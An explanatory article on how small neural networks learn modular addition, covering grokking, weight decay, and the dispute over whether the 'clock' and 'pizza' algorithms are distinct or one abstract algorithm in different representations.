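# Which algorithm a network groks when several generalizing solutions fit the data

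## Modular addition, grokking, and solutions that test accuracy cannot tell apart

To compute the modular sum (a + b) mod p, add the two whole numbers, divide by p and keep the remainder. Hours on a clock work this way with p = 12: six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2. People who study how neural networks learn often use modular addition because a network that solves it can be small enough to analyze completely. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) compare the task to the fruit fly in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*. Two networks can both get every sum right and still appear to use different methods. Researchers disagree about whether the methods really differ and about what determines which one a network learns.

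### The task and the training setup

Here is a corner of the addition table for p = 12. Parentheses mark sums that the experimenter keeps out of training.

| a \ b | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **6** | 10 | (11) | 0 | 1 |
| **7** | 11 | 0 | (1) | (2) |
| **8** | (0) | 1 | (2) | 3 |
| **9** | 1 | (2) | 3 | (4) |

The table has p² cells. The experimenter picks some at random as the training set and tests the network on the rest, the held-out pairs. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used p = 113, which gives 12,769 pairs. They trained on 30 percent of these, about 3,800, and tested on the other 8,900 or so.

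Anyone who knew that the symbols were numbers could easily fill in the missing cells, but the network isn't told this. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), the paper that opened this line of work, stresses that each number enters as an abstract symbol with no internal structure, and likens the task to a Sudoku. Each number is typically input as a "one-hot" vector, a row of p entries, all 0 except for a single 1 marking which number it is, so the input doesn't show that 8 is next to 9.

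The network first turns each symbol into an embedding, a learned vector that represents the number (128 entries long in Nanda and colleagues' networks). Later layers combine the embeddings of a and b. Some experiments use a multilayer perceptron, a stack of weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function between them. Others use a small transformer, the architecture behind language models, which adds an attention mechanism that moves information between input positions. In both, the last layer produces p scores called logits, one for each candidate answer, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) accordingly treats modular addition as classification into p classes. The labels don't indicate which numbers are close to each other (if the answer is 2, then 3 is as wrong as 9), so any cyclic order in a trained network must have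 developed during training.

### Grokking and weight decay

Grokking is a jump to high accuracy on unseen inputs long after a network has fitted its training set. In Power and colleagues' best-known run, the operation was division mod 97, with half the table as training data. Training accuracy was close to perfect before 1,000 update steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely rose before 100,000 steps and approached 100% only near a million. That run used no weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each update, so that a weight stays large only if the error signal keeps renewing it. When Power and colleagues added weight decay on a different task (composing permutations of five objects), the network needed less than half as much data as it did with most of the other interventions they tried.

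Nanda and colleagues found that their networks, trained on modular addition with weight decay, memorized the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes through the data. From then until about pass 9,400, a mechanism that also works on unseen pairs grew inside the network while test accuracy stayed low. Over the next few thousand passes, weight decay removed the memorized answers and test accuracy rose sharply. Weight decay favored the general mechanism because it fits the same training data with smaller weights. These networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar pressure, but the million-step run on division shows that this requirement depends on the setup. The gradual build-up seems to be more general. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) split networks into the layers that form a representation and the final layer that reads logits from it. They found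 on several tasks that the representation improves steadily well before test accuracy jumps.

### Why numbers end up on a circle

Since modular addition wraps around, a circle is a natural place to put the numbers. The standard form of the embedding sends a to the point

(cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p)),

where the whole number k is the frequency: it sets how many times the numbers 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. Adding b to a then corresponds to turning further by the angle of b, and going past p costs nothing, because p steps make k full turns and lead back to the start.

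With p = 12 and k = 1, the numbers are arranged as on an ordinary clock face, in steps of 30 degrees. With k = 5, each step is 150 degrees, and the order around the circle is 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2, 7. Adding angles still gives the correct sum mod 12. For example, 8 is at 120 degrees and 6 is at 180, and these add to 300 degrees, the position of 2. With k = 3, the numbers 0, 4 and 8 all land on one point, so a later layer could not distinguish them from that circle alone. As Tan and colleagues note, the map is one-to-one exactly when k and p share no common factor, so a prime p makes every frequency from 1 to p − 1 usable. Frequencies k and p − k are mirror images and count as one, which leaves 56 for p = 113.

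Once a network has extracted the combined angle, it can give each candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which peaks at 1 when c is the right answer. One frequency is enough in principle, but for p = 113 the closest wrong candidates score 0.998. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap considerably, because a number next to the right answer on one circle is usually far from it on another. The waves reinforce each other at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

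Trained networks do contain such circles. Power and colleagues saw circular patterns in their first plots, and Nanda and colleagues traced the computation in their main network to five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Pearce and colleagues' network for p = 67 used 4, 5, 7 and 26. They remark that nothing is special about those four, and other runs ended with other sets. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, moved a normalizing step to different places in a transformer. This changed the speed of grokking a great deal, but every variant they compared in this way learned periodic embeddings.

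Tan and colleagues offer an explanation for the circle. A well-known theory of classifiers predicts that a network with 97 answers should spread them over 96 dimensions, as far apart as possible. Their networks for p = 97 used essentially two. By their calculation, the spread-out arrangement improves the training loss by at most a fixed amount, however many answers there are, while the circle reduces the size of the weights by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of answers. So the larger p is, the less weight decay is needed to favor the circle. This matches practice only loosely, since Nanda and colleagues' network kept five circles and therefore used about ten dimensions, though that is still far fewer than the 112 the classifier theory predicts for it. Pearce and colleagues also mention perceptrons that treat the two inputs asymmetrically and generalize with less circular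 embeddings.

### What the held-out pairs can and cannot show

A network that has memorized its training set and a network that has found a general method perform identically on the training pairs, but the memorizing network does little better than guessing on held-out pairs. Test sets are ordinarily used to detect this difference, and they do so well for grokking.

Test accuracy cannot distinguish two networks once both generalize, meaning that their weights produce right answers on unseen inputs as well as on the training set. Modular addition has only p² inputs, or 12,769 pairs for p = 113, and two networks that are right on all of them give the same answer to every possible input. In most machine learning, a better test might reveal a difference, but here no further test exists unless the experimenter changes the task. Evidence about which algorithm each network uses therefore has to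 come from what happens before the answer, including the logits, since accuracy depends only on which logit is highest.

Test accuracy can also fail to distinguish between solutions outside modular addition. Sun and Toneva (2026) deliberately built such a case in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, using the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six procedures by hand, four that sort the list and check the result and two that use counting to catch duplicates, and turned each into 100 different transformers. All 600 scored above 96 percent, so accuracy didn't show which ones sort and which ones count, but a comparison of internal activity clearly separated the two families.

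He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, prove a stricter version by constructing a network with feedback loops and a simple chain without them that have the same output probabilities for every input when read at a fixed delay. No number of such input-output trials can distinguish the two, but recording a single interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

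### Three ways for two networks to differ

"They compute it differently" can refer to a difference in algorithm, circuit or representation, and much of the later dispute comes from people using the phrase in different senses. An algorithm is the procedure a trained network uses to get from input to answer. A circuit is the set of neurons and weights that carries out an algorithm in one network. A representation is the pattern of internal activity that stands for an input or an intermediate result.

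The distinction resembles one that the neuroscientist David Marr drew for brains. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains Marr's version with a cash register. The register's task is to add, and it can do this in decimal or binary, with matching rules for carrying, using gears or silicon. Marr put the number system and the procedure on a single level. For modular addition, they have to be treated separately because a network can change one and keep the other.

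Two networks that both add angles use the same algorithm with different representations if one uses frequency 14 and the other uses frequency 35. If both use frequency 14 but compute the sum with different neurons, only their circuits differ. Two networks can also have matching embeddings, with the numbers placed on the same circle, but use different algorithms because one adds the angles and the other combines the two points in another way.

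Differences between circuits are the easiest to find and the least informative about which algorithm a network uses. He, Wu and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100 percent accuracy, but the smallest group of units that carried the running answer had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Language models that differed only in their random starting point likewise needed two attention heads in some cases and three in others for the same grammatical task. These differences don't show that the networks follow different procedures. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism (2026)* reports that a search for circuits on prompts with rarer or more common words found structurally distinct circuits that implement the same computation.

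Whether two procedures count as one algorithm also depends on how much detail goes into the description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with breadth-first search, which explores a network of points by visiting all the neighbors of a point, then all of their neighbors. One programmer may store the points in a linked list and another in a queue. The compiled code can differ a lot, but most people would still call it the same search. Sun and Toneva found that formal definitions of sameness gave pathological results when they ignored the level of description, so they tied their own definition to a chosen level. The two sides of the debate over modular addition do not always choose the same level. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) concluded that networks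 trained on one fixed set of sums can learn qualitatively different algorithms, chiefly the two named in the title. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) replied that these networks run one algorithm on equivalent representations.

Examining a network's internals may also fail to identify a single algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to report whether exactly one of two inputs is on, which was small enough for them to list every possible explanation. Many different parts of the network could each compute the answer alone, and most of those parts had more than one consistent interpretation. Two rival algorithms both passed the standard test, which swaps internal values between inputs and checks that the output changes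 as the algorithm predicts. A good match between a network and a proposed algorithm is therefore weaker evidence than it seems unless someone has also tested rival algorithms. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models (2025)* also questions the categories themselves, because the line between algorithm and implementation is blurred in neural networks.

### The two questions

Explaining why a network learns one solution rather than another requires a few more terms. Initialization is the setting of the weights before the first update, usually to small random values. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as those initial weights and the order of the data. Path dependence is the sensitivity of the final model to the details and order of its training. A seed can affect the final model in more than one way, depending on the training setup. Nanda and colleagues used the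 whole training set for every update, so data order could not affect the result, but the initial weights and the random choice of training pairs still could.

The first question is whether the solutions that researchers have reported for modular addition are different algorithms or forms of one algorithm. The second is what determines which solution a network learns when several fit the data equally well. The possible factors are the objective, the optimizer, the random initialization, earlier training on something else, and a preference that the experimenter adds to training. The second question has interested people who worry that an AI system's values might depend on its training path. Answering it requires answering the first, because if there is only one algorithm, the only thing left to explain is which form of it the network learns.

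## The case for distinct algorithms: the clock and the pizza

The claim that networks learn modular addition by more than one algorithm comes from Zhong and colleagues at MIT. They started from the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found in a small transformer, named it the clock, and studied networks that lack the part it relies on. These networks still learned to add perfectly, and their internals matched a different procedure, which the group named the pizza. Both algorithms start by placing the two inputs on a circle and end by scoring every candidate answer, but they differ in the step between.

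### How the clock works

Let w = 2πk/p, so that the number a sits at the angle wa, at the point (cos wa, sin wa). The clock adds the angles of the two inputs. A network works with coordinates rather than angles, so it has to get the coordinates of the sum from two trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Every term on the right multiplies a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b, and this multiplication is the one demanding step. The scoring afterwards needs only fixed weights. The last layer stores cos(wc) and sin(wc) for each candidate answer c and computes the logit

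cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the right answer.

For 8 + 6 mod 12 with k = 1, each unit adds 30 degrees. 8 is at 240 degrees, the point (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180 degrees, the point (−1, 0). The first identity gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the second gives (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, the position of 2.

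Attention can multiply one input by another, which a weighted sum with fixed weights can't do. An attention head outputs a weighted average of the contents of the input positions, with weights that depend on the inputs. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the weight on a was close to one half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. The contents were also waves, so multiplying weight by content produced terms such as cos(wa)·cos(wb), which the identities require.

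Nanda and colleagues called this procedure Fourier multiplication and gave several kinds of evidence for it. The network has a layer of 512 ReLU units after attention, each of which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For 433 of these units, a formula built from products of two waves at a single frequency accounted for more than 85 percent of the variation in activity. Replacing the 433 units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 percent. Five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), one for each of the network's frequencies, explained 95 percent of the variance in the logits. Deleting those five frequencies from the logits made the network worse than guessing, while deleting everything else lowered the loss by 70 percent. Four networks with other seeds gave the same results, with three or four frequencies each.

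### How the pizza works

Zhong and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers on addition mod 59. Model B has ordinary attention. In Model A, they replaced the learned attention weights with a constant, so the two embeddings count equally whatever the inputs. (The start of section 4 of their paper mistakenly swaps the two models.) Attention in Model A can only add the two embeddings, not multiply them. Apart from a factor of two, the sum is the midpoint between two points on the circle.

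The midpoint of the points for a and b is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The part in the second pair of brackets is a direction that depends only on the sum. The factor in front depends only on the difference between the inputs and sets how far the midpoint is from the center. When this factor is negative, the midpoint moves to the opposite side.

The midpoint's angle is either half the answer's angle or half a turn away from that. With p = 12, the sums 1 + 1, 0 + 2 and 8 + 6 all equal 2, but the first two have midpoints at 30 degrees and the third has its midpoint at 210 degrees, directly opposite. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the center. Each answer therefore has a pair of opposite slices of the disc, and the network has to determine which pair contains the midpoint. The name "pizza" comes from these slices.

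To turn the half angle into the full angle, the network has to double it, and it can do this with absolute values. Two ReLU units are enough to compute one, since ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. The doubling rests on the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

The two sides agree exactly at every multiple of 45 degrees and differ by at most 0.17 elsewhere. If x and y are the coordinates of the midpoint, setting t = w(a + b)/2 gives

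|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b)).

Doing the same along axes turned by 45 degrees gives the sine:

(|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · sin(w(a + b)).

The absolute values have removed the sign, so it no longer matters on which side of the center the midpoint was. Scoring then works as in the clock, and the logit for candidate c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the clock's logit times a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are.

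For 8 + 6 mod 12, the midpoint of (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0) is (−0.75, −0.43), at 210 degrees and 0.87 from the center. The first formula gives 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32, and the second gives (1.18 − 0.32)/√2 = 0.61. The point (0.32, 0.61) is at about 63 degrees. Exact doubling would give 60 degrees, but 2 is still by far the nearest position, so it gets the highest score.

Trained networks use many more units than this two-term recipe requires. Zhong and colleagues analyzed a perceptron that adds the two embeddings and found that it used 44 hidden units for a single circle. Each unit computed a different weighted sum of the midpoint's two coordinates, and their combined output closely matched a cosine of the doubled angle.

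Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out why many units together double the angle accurately. They studied transformers with constant attention, like Model A. Each ReLU unit in a circle responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction, and these preferred directions are spread fairly evenly around the circle. A unit whose preferred direction is at angle φ contributes to the logits at angle 2φ. Since ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, each unit's output splits into a linear half and an absolute-value half. When the outputs are summed around the circle, the linear halves cancel and the absolute-value halves add up to a wave at the doubled angle. Yip and colleagues describe this sum as numerical integration, in which each unit contributes one rectangle under a curve. In their main network, the sum was within 3 to 5 percent of the exact integral at all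 four frequencies.

They then trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every unit had the same main frequency in its input and its output. Those 100 networks had 358 circles between them, and the error stayed below 10 percent in 82 percent of the circles. The account therefore fits most networks of this kind, but not all.

The factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| doesn't depend on how the network does the doubling. Zhong and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) that treats a and b alike equals cos(w(a − b)/2) times some function of a + b. A network that adds the embeddings first will therefore carry this factor into its later layers, so they identify the pizza algorithm by the factor in the logits rather than by a particular arrangement of units.

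### Where the pizza fails and how networks repair it

For 0 + 6 mod 12, the two points are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their midpoint is the center. The midpoint therefore has no direction, the factor is |cos(−90°)| = 0, and every candidate gets the same score. The same happens for 1 + 7, 2 + 8 and every other pair of opposite points, although their answers differ. The clock still works for these pairs because it adds angles, and 0 degrees plus 180 degrees is 180 degrees, the position of 6.

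Adding more circles of the same kind would not help when p = 12, because the factor for 0 + 6 is zero at every odd k, and the candidates 0 and 6 land on the same point at every even k. A prime such as 59 is easier, because no two of 59 equally spaced points are exactly opposite, and a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not on another. Model A used frequencies 3, 17 and 44. For inputs that differ by 10, the factor is about 0.03 at frequency 3, 0.93 at 17 and 0.13 at 44. The circle at frequency 17 therefore supplies nearly all of the score for these pairs, and other circles do so for other differences.

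Zhong and colleagues tested this by deleting everything except chosen circles from the embeddings of Model A, the pizza network. With one circle left, Model A got 32.8 percent of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles, it got 91.4 percent right. Model B got 100 percent right with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on a − b. Both networks need several circles, but only Model A needs them to get sums right at values of a − b where a single circle fails.

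Model A also contained a second kind of repair. Each of its three main circles had a companion at twice the frequency, where points that are nearly opposite on the main circle lie close together. The companion's contribution to the logit is

−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)),

with w taken from the main circle. For inputs that differ by 10, the main circle at frequency 3 has a factor of 0.03 and its companion has a factor of almost exactly 1. When the inputs are equal, the main circle is at its strongest and the companion subtracts from it. The companions thus even out the scores. By the end of training they mattered little in Model A, which still got 99.7 percent right without them. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that they form early, when the main circles need help, and that weight decay later shrinks them.

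Yip and colleagues found companions that mattered more. In their main network, the clock's formula explained 98 percent of the variance in the complete logits and the pizza's only 86 percent, even though attention was constant. When they kept only the contribution of the absolute values, the pizza's formula explained 99 percent and the clock's 85 percent. The network was doubling half angles as the pizza does, but the companions canceled most of the factor that normally identifies the pizza. Yip and colleagues used a much weaker weight decay than Zhong and colleagues (0.01 against 2), which may be why their companions persisted. Their result makes it harder to identify algorithms from logits, because a pizza with strong companions can have nearly the same logits as a clock.

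### Telling the two apart in trained networks

Zhong and colleagues isolated each of Model A's three main circles by removing the other circles from the embeddings, then compared the resulting logits with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance each time, and the clock formula about 75 percent.

The 75 percent doesn't show that Model A is mostly a clock, because the two formulas overlap so much that even a perfect pizza would give a similar number. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, generated artificial logits from each formula and found that each explained 81 percent of the variance in the other's logits. Nanda and colleagues' 95 percent for the clock formula therefore doesn't rule out a pizza, which nobody had described at the time.

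Showing that a network represents the sum on a circle is even weaker evidence of which algorithm it uses, because both algorithms produce that representation. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) relies mainly on a representation of a + b in the internal activity of three language models to infer that they use the clock for ordinary addition.

Zhong and colleagues defined two measures to classify large numbers of networks automatically. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two input embeddings. For inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, they calculate the gradient of c's logit with respect to the embedding of a and with respect to the embedding of b. They then take the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Gradient symmetricity is the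 average of this similarity over 100 random choices of a, b and c.

In the pizza, only the sum of the two embeddings affects the logits, so nudging either embedding has the same effect and the similarity between the two gradients is 1. In the clock, the effect of nudging a's embedding depends on b's embedding, and vice versa. For an exact clock, the angle between the gradients is w(a − b), so the similarity averages to zero over random inputs.

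The second measure, distance irrelevance, uses only the logit of the correct answer. Zhong and colleagues group the input pairs by the difference a − b, calculate the standard deviation of the correct logit within each group, average over the groups and divide by the standard deviation over all pairs. In an exact pizza, every pair in a group has the same correct logit, so the result is 0. A value near 1 means that the correct logit hardly depends on a − b.

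| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (constant attention) | 99.37% | 0.17 |
| Model B (ordinary attention) | 33.36% | 0.85 |
| Exact pizza | 100% | 0 |
| Exact clock | 0% on average | undefined |

The entry for the exact clock is undefined because its correct logit is the same for every pair, so there is no variation to divide up. In a real clock network, distance irrelevance therefore reflects the network's imperfections. A high value shows that the pizza's pattern is absent, but it doesn't show that the network multiplies. Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of a pizza and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out a clock.

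Perceptrons show why this caution is needed. Sager and colleagues' networks have no attention, yet their distance irrelevance was above 0.97 in every run, well above the 0.6 cutoff for the clock. Zhong and colleagues also measured very high values in one-layer perceptrons that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. When they isolated circles in one of these networks, the logits resembled the clock's pattern but didn't match it. They left such networks for later work.

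Model B also differs noticeably from an exact clock. Its gradient symmetricity of 33 percent is far below Model A's but above the zero that an exact clock would average. The measures show that the two networks compute their logits differently, but they do not establish that Model B contains only a clock.

### Varying the strength of attention

Models A and B are two extremes, so Zhong and colleagues trained networks in between. They introduced an attention rate α, which runs from 0 to 1, and replaced each learned attention weight M with

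αM + (1 − α).

At α = 0 every attention weight is 1, as in Model A. At α = 1 the network has ordinary attention, as in Model B. In one set of runs they drew α at random and kept the width (the number of entries in each embedding, with which the other layers scale) at 128. In another set they also drew the width at random between 32 and 512. A third set used two to four layers. They trained on 80 percent of the 3,481 pairs for 20,000 passes and kept only the runs in which the network ended up getting every held-out pair right.

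Among the one-layer networks with circular embeddings, low attention rates mostly led to pizzas and high rates to clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The attention rate at this boundary increased roughly linearly with network width. The pattern hardly changed when the networks used a smoother function in place of ReLU, had separate embeddings for the two input positions, or received an equals sign as part of the input.

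Their explanation is that the more prominent part of the network determines the algorithm. Strong attention provides the multiplication that the clock needs, and the other layers can easily compute absolute values, which are all the pizza needs. Widening the network makes those layers more capable, but an attention weight is still a single number, so a wide network needs a higher attention rate to learn the clock. If this is right, a sufficiently wide network should sometimes learn a pizza even with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues tried this at width 1,024 and, after several attempts, got a pizza with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5 percent and a distance irrelevance of 0.156.

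Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, also describe the clock and the pizza as distinct procedures that emerge under different hyperparameters and architectures.

The sweep shows how architecture affects which algorithm a network learns, but it does not test the effect of training history. Every run started from new random weights, used the same optimizer and weight decay, and kept one attention rate throughout. Zhong and colleagues did not train a network at a low rate until it had learned a pizza and then raise the rate to see whether it kept the pizza. The sweep also does not isolate the effect of the seed, because neighboring runs that learned different algorithms differed in both their random weights and their attention rates. Runs at the lower end provide little evidence about preference between the algorithms, since attention cannot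 multiply at α = 0 and the network therefore cannot compute the clock in the usual way. Runs near the boundary are more informative because a network can learn either algorithm there.

### Hybrids and solutions without circles

The two measures change continuously across the boundary, so Zhong and colleagues suggest that some networks are hybrids, using some circles for a clock and others for a pizza. A network can combine the two because each circle adds its own term to the logits.

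Nanda and colleagues' original network, on which the clock was modeled, may be such a hybrid. By their analysis, only two of its four attention heads multiplied waves, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two heads had weights that added up to one and nearly identical contents, so together they passed on the plain sum of the two embeddings at all five frequencies. The ReLU layer therefore received little more than this sum at frequencies 14, 41 and 42, and the pizza algorithm starts from the same sum.

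Most of the networks in the sweep fit neither description, because their embeddings did not pass the test for circles. Zhong and colleagues took the four directions in which the embeddings varied most and measured how closely each followed a wave of a single frequency. They counted a network as circular if the average score was at least 99.5 percent. Of the successful one-layer runs, 34.31 percent passed. The shares were 9.95, 11.55 and 6.08 percent with two, three and four layers. Some of the other networks arranged the numbers along a line, and some along a looping curve in three dimensions. Non-circular embeddings also appeared in one-layer networks at low attention rates.

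The group did not work out how these networks add, so it is unclear how many further algorithms they contain. The test is also strict enough to reject some networks that do use circles. If two circles are about equally large, the directions of greatest variation can mix their frequencies, and then none of those directions closely follows a single wave. The sweep's result about clocks and pizzas therefore covers about a third of the successful one-layer networks and a much smaller share of the deeper ones. Even within that third, the distinction is disputed, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues maintain that the clock does not occur naturally in trained networks.

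## The case for one algorithm in different representations

The opposing case comes from two overlapping teams, mostly at McGill University and the Mila institute in Montreal. They defend the universality hypothesis that networks trained on related tasks arrive at similar internal solutions, whatever their architecture or starting weights. If the hypothesis holds, understanding one network helps us understand others. The clock and the pizza looked like a counterexample, but McCracken and colleagues argued that the two are different circuits for one abstract algorithm. Later in 2025, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues went further and argued that trained networks don't use the clock at all.

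### How each frequency narrows the answer

McCracken and colleagues start with the input to a single ReLU unit in the first layer after the embeddings (and after attention, if there is any). In their model, this input is a wave in a plus a wave in b, both at the same frequency k:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where w = 2πk/p.

The phases φ and ψ determine which values of a and b the unit responds to most strongly. The unit's output weights also form a wave at frequency k, which peaks at the sum of those two values. A unit that responds most to a = 20 and b = 30 therefore raises the logit of 50 the most.

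It also raises the logits of some wrong answers. Take p = 59 and frequency 15, one of the circles in the pizza network Model A (listed earlier as 44, its mirror image). Adding 1 to a number turns its angle by 15/59 of a circle, or about 91.5 degrees. Adding 4 turns it by 60/59 of a circle, or one full turn and about 6 degrees, so numbers 4 apart are neighbors on this circle. A unit that raises the logit of 50 raises those of 46 and 54 almost as much, and those of 42 and 58 only slightly less, but 51 is about a quarter turn away. The circle narrows the answer to a group of numbers spaced 4 apart but barely distinguishes between the closest ones.

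McCracken and colleagues call such a family an approximate coset. An exact coset appears when the frequency shares a factor with the modulus. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, numbers that differ by 6 land on exactly the same point, so the unit's response depends only on the remainder after division by 6. The Chinese Remainder Theorem shows how to combine such remainders. If the divisors have no common factors, the remainders determine a number uniquely, up to a multiple of the divisors' product. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

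The theorem can't split up a prime such as 59, but several approximate cosets can do a similar job. Model A's other two circles have frequencies 17 and 3, at which the near-repeats come every 7 and every 20 numbers. If all three circles count equally and each scores candidates by a cosine, the scores for 20 + 30 are as follows (the totals use unrounded scores):

| Candidate | Frequency 15 | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Total |
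|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 54 (4 away) | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 1.86 |
| 57 (7 away) | 0.19 | 0.99 | −0.62 | 0.56 |
| 11 (20 away) | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 1.94 |

Each wrong candidate in the table scores almost as high as 50 on one circle but falls behind on the others. No wrong candidate totals more than 1.94. McCracken and colleagues call this procedure the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

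They also estimate how many frequencies a network needs. A wrong candidate is a serious rival only if it is close to the right answer on most circles at once. If the frequencies are random, the chance of this falls exponentially with the number of circles, while the number of candidates grows only in proportion to p. The number of frequencies therefore has to grow only with the logarithm of p. If ρ is the desired probability of success and δ is the desired lead over every wrong answer, divided by the number of frequencies m, their condition is

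m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For an even chance of a lead of about 0.16 per frequency, this reduces to m > ln p, or at least five frequencies for p = 59 and nine for p = 4,999. The derivation replaces each cosine with a parabola, which overstates the lead, so the formula is only an estimate. Still, when McCracken and colleagues trained perceptrons with moduli up to 4,999 and transformers with moduli up to 4,013, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve.

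Perceptrons with a single hidden layer that take one-hot inputs without a learned embedding are an exception. They use about p/2 frequencies, which is nearly all of them. Adding an embedding or a second hidden layer reduces this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues don't know why, and they ask whether the two kinds of network learn something significantly different.

### How much the remainder account explains

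McCracken and colleagues prove that every unit of their form responds only on approximate cosets, but as they acknowledge, this follows almost directly from the definition. An approximate coset can extend any number of steps in either direction, so any single wave satisfies the theorem. The stronger evidence is how well the waves fit trained networks.

Waves fit the inputs to the units well. McCracken and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, then replaced those inputs with the fitted waves, and accuracy stayed at 100 percent in most settings. In perceptrons, sums of separate waves in a and b were enough in every layer. In transformers, they were enough only in the first layer, and later layers also needed waves in a + b.

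The evidence that networks lean toward the actual theorem is mixed. McCracken and colleagues expected networks to prefer exact cosets when the modulus has factors. Over 100,000 seeds with modulus 91, which is 7 × 13, the perceptrons learned every frequency about equally often, as they did with the prime 89. With modulus 66, all the architectures preferred frequencies that give exact cosets. McCracken and colleagues treat the first result as support because networks seem to do the same thing for primes and composites, and the second because networks use exact cosets when they exist. A consistent preference at both composite moduli would have been stronger evidence.

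They also offer an explanation for the looping embeddings that Zhong and colleagues left unexplained. If one axis of a plot shows a wave of frequency 35 and the other a wave of frequency 8, the points trace a loop even though the network contains two ordinary circles. This explains some of the plots, but not why about two thirds of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks failed their test for circles. That test scores each direction separately, so a network with pure waves of different frequencies would pass.

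### The disc and the torus

The abstract account allows clocks and pizzas to differ in their details, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that even the details hardly differ. They take all the units with the same frequency and examine the shape that the units' inputs form over all p² pairs. This shape depends on the phases.

Suppose that φ = ψ in every unit. The angle-sum formula for the cosine then turns a unit's input into

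cos φ · (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ · (sin wa + sin wb).

The two brackets are the same for every unit, and only the multipliers in front of them vary. The units' inputs therefore depend on just two independent numbers, the coordinates of the sum of the two points on the circle, however many units the network has. Over all pairs, these sums fill a disc, which is the pizza's disc at twice the size.

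If φ and ψ vary independently from unit to unit, the same formula gives

cos φ · cos wa − sin φ · sin wa + cos ψ · cos wb − sin ψ · sin wb.

The inputs now contain four independent numbers, the two coordinates of a's point on one circle and the two coordinates of b's point on another. The set of all such pairs of points is a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, in four dimensions.

Adding the two points turns the torus into the disc:

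(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₄).

The disc is therefore a projection of the torus that loses information. Pairs of opposite inputs are distinct on the torus but all land at the center of the disc, so a network with the full torus can distinguish pairs that a network with only the pizza's disc cannot.

In the clock, the units should instead receive the position of a + b on a single circle. Computing that position requires multiplying waves in a by waves in b, but inputs of the additive form only add a wave in a to a wave in b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". The theorem excludes the clock only because it assumes additive inputs, so the conclusion depends on whether trained networks have such inputs.

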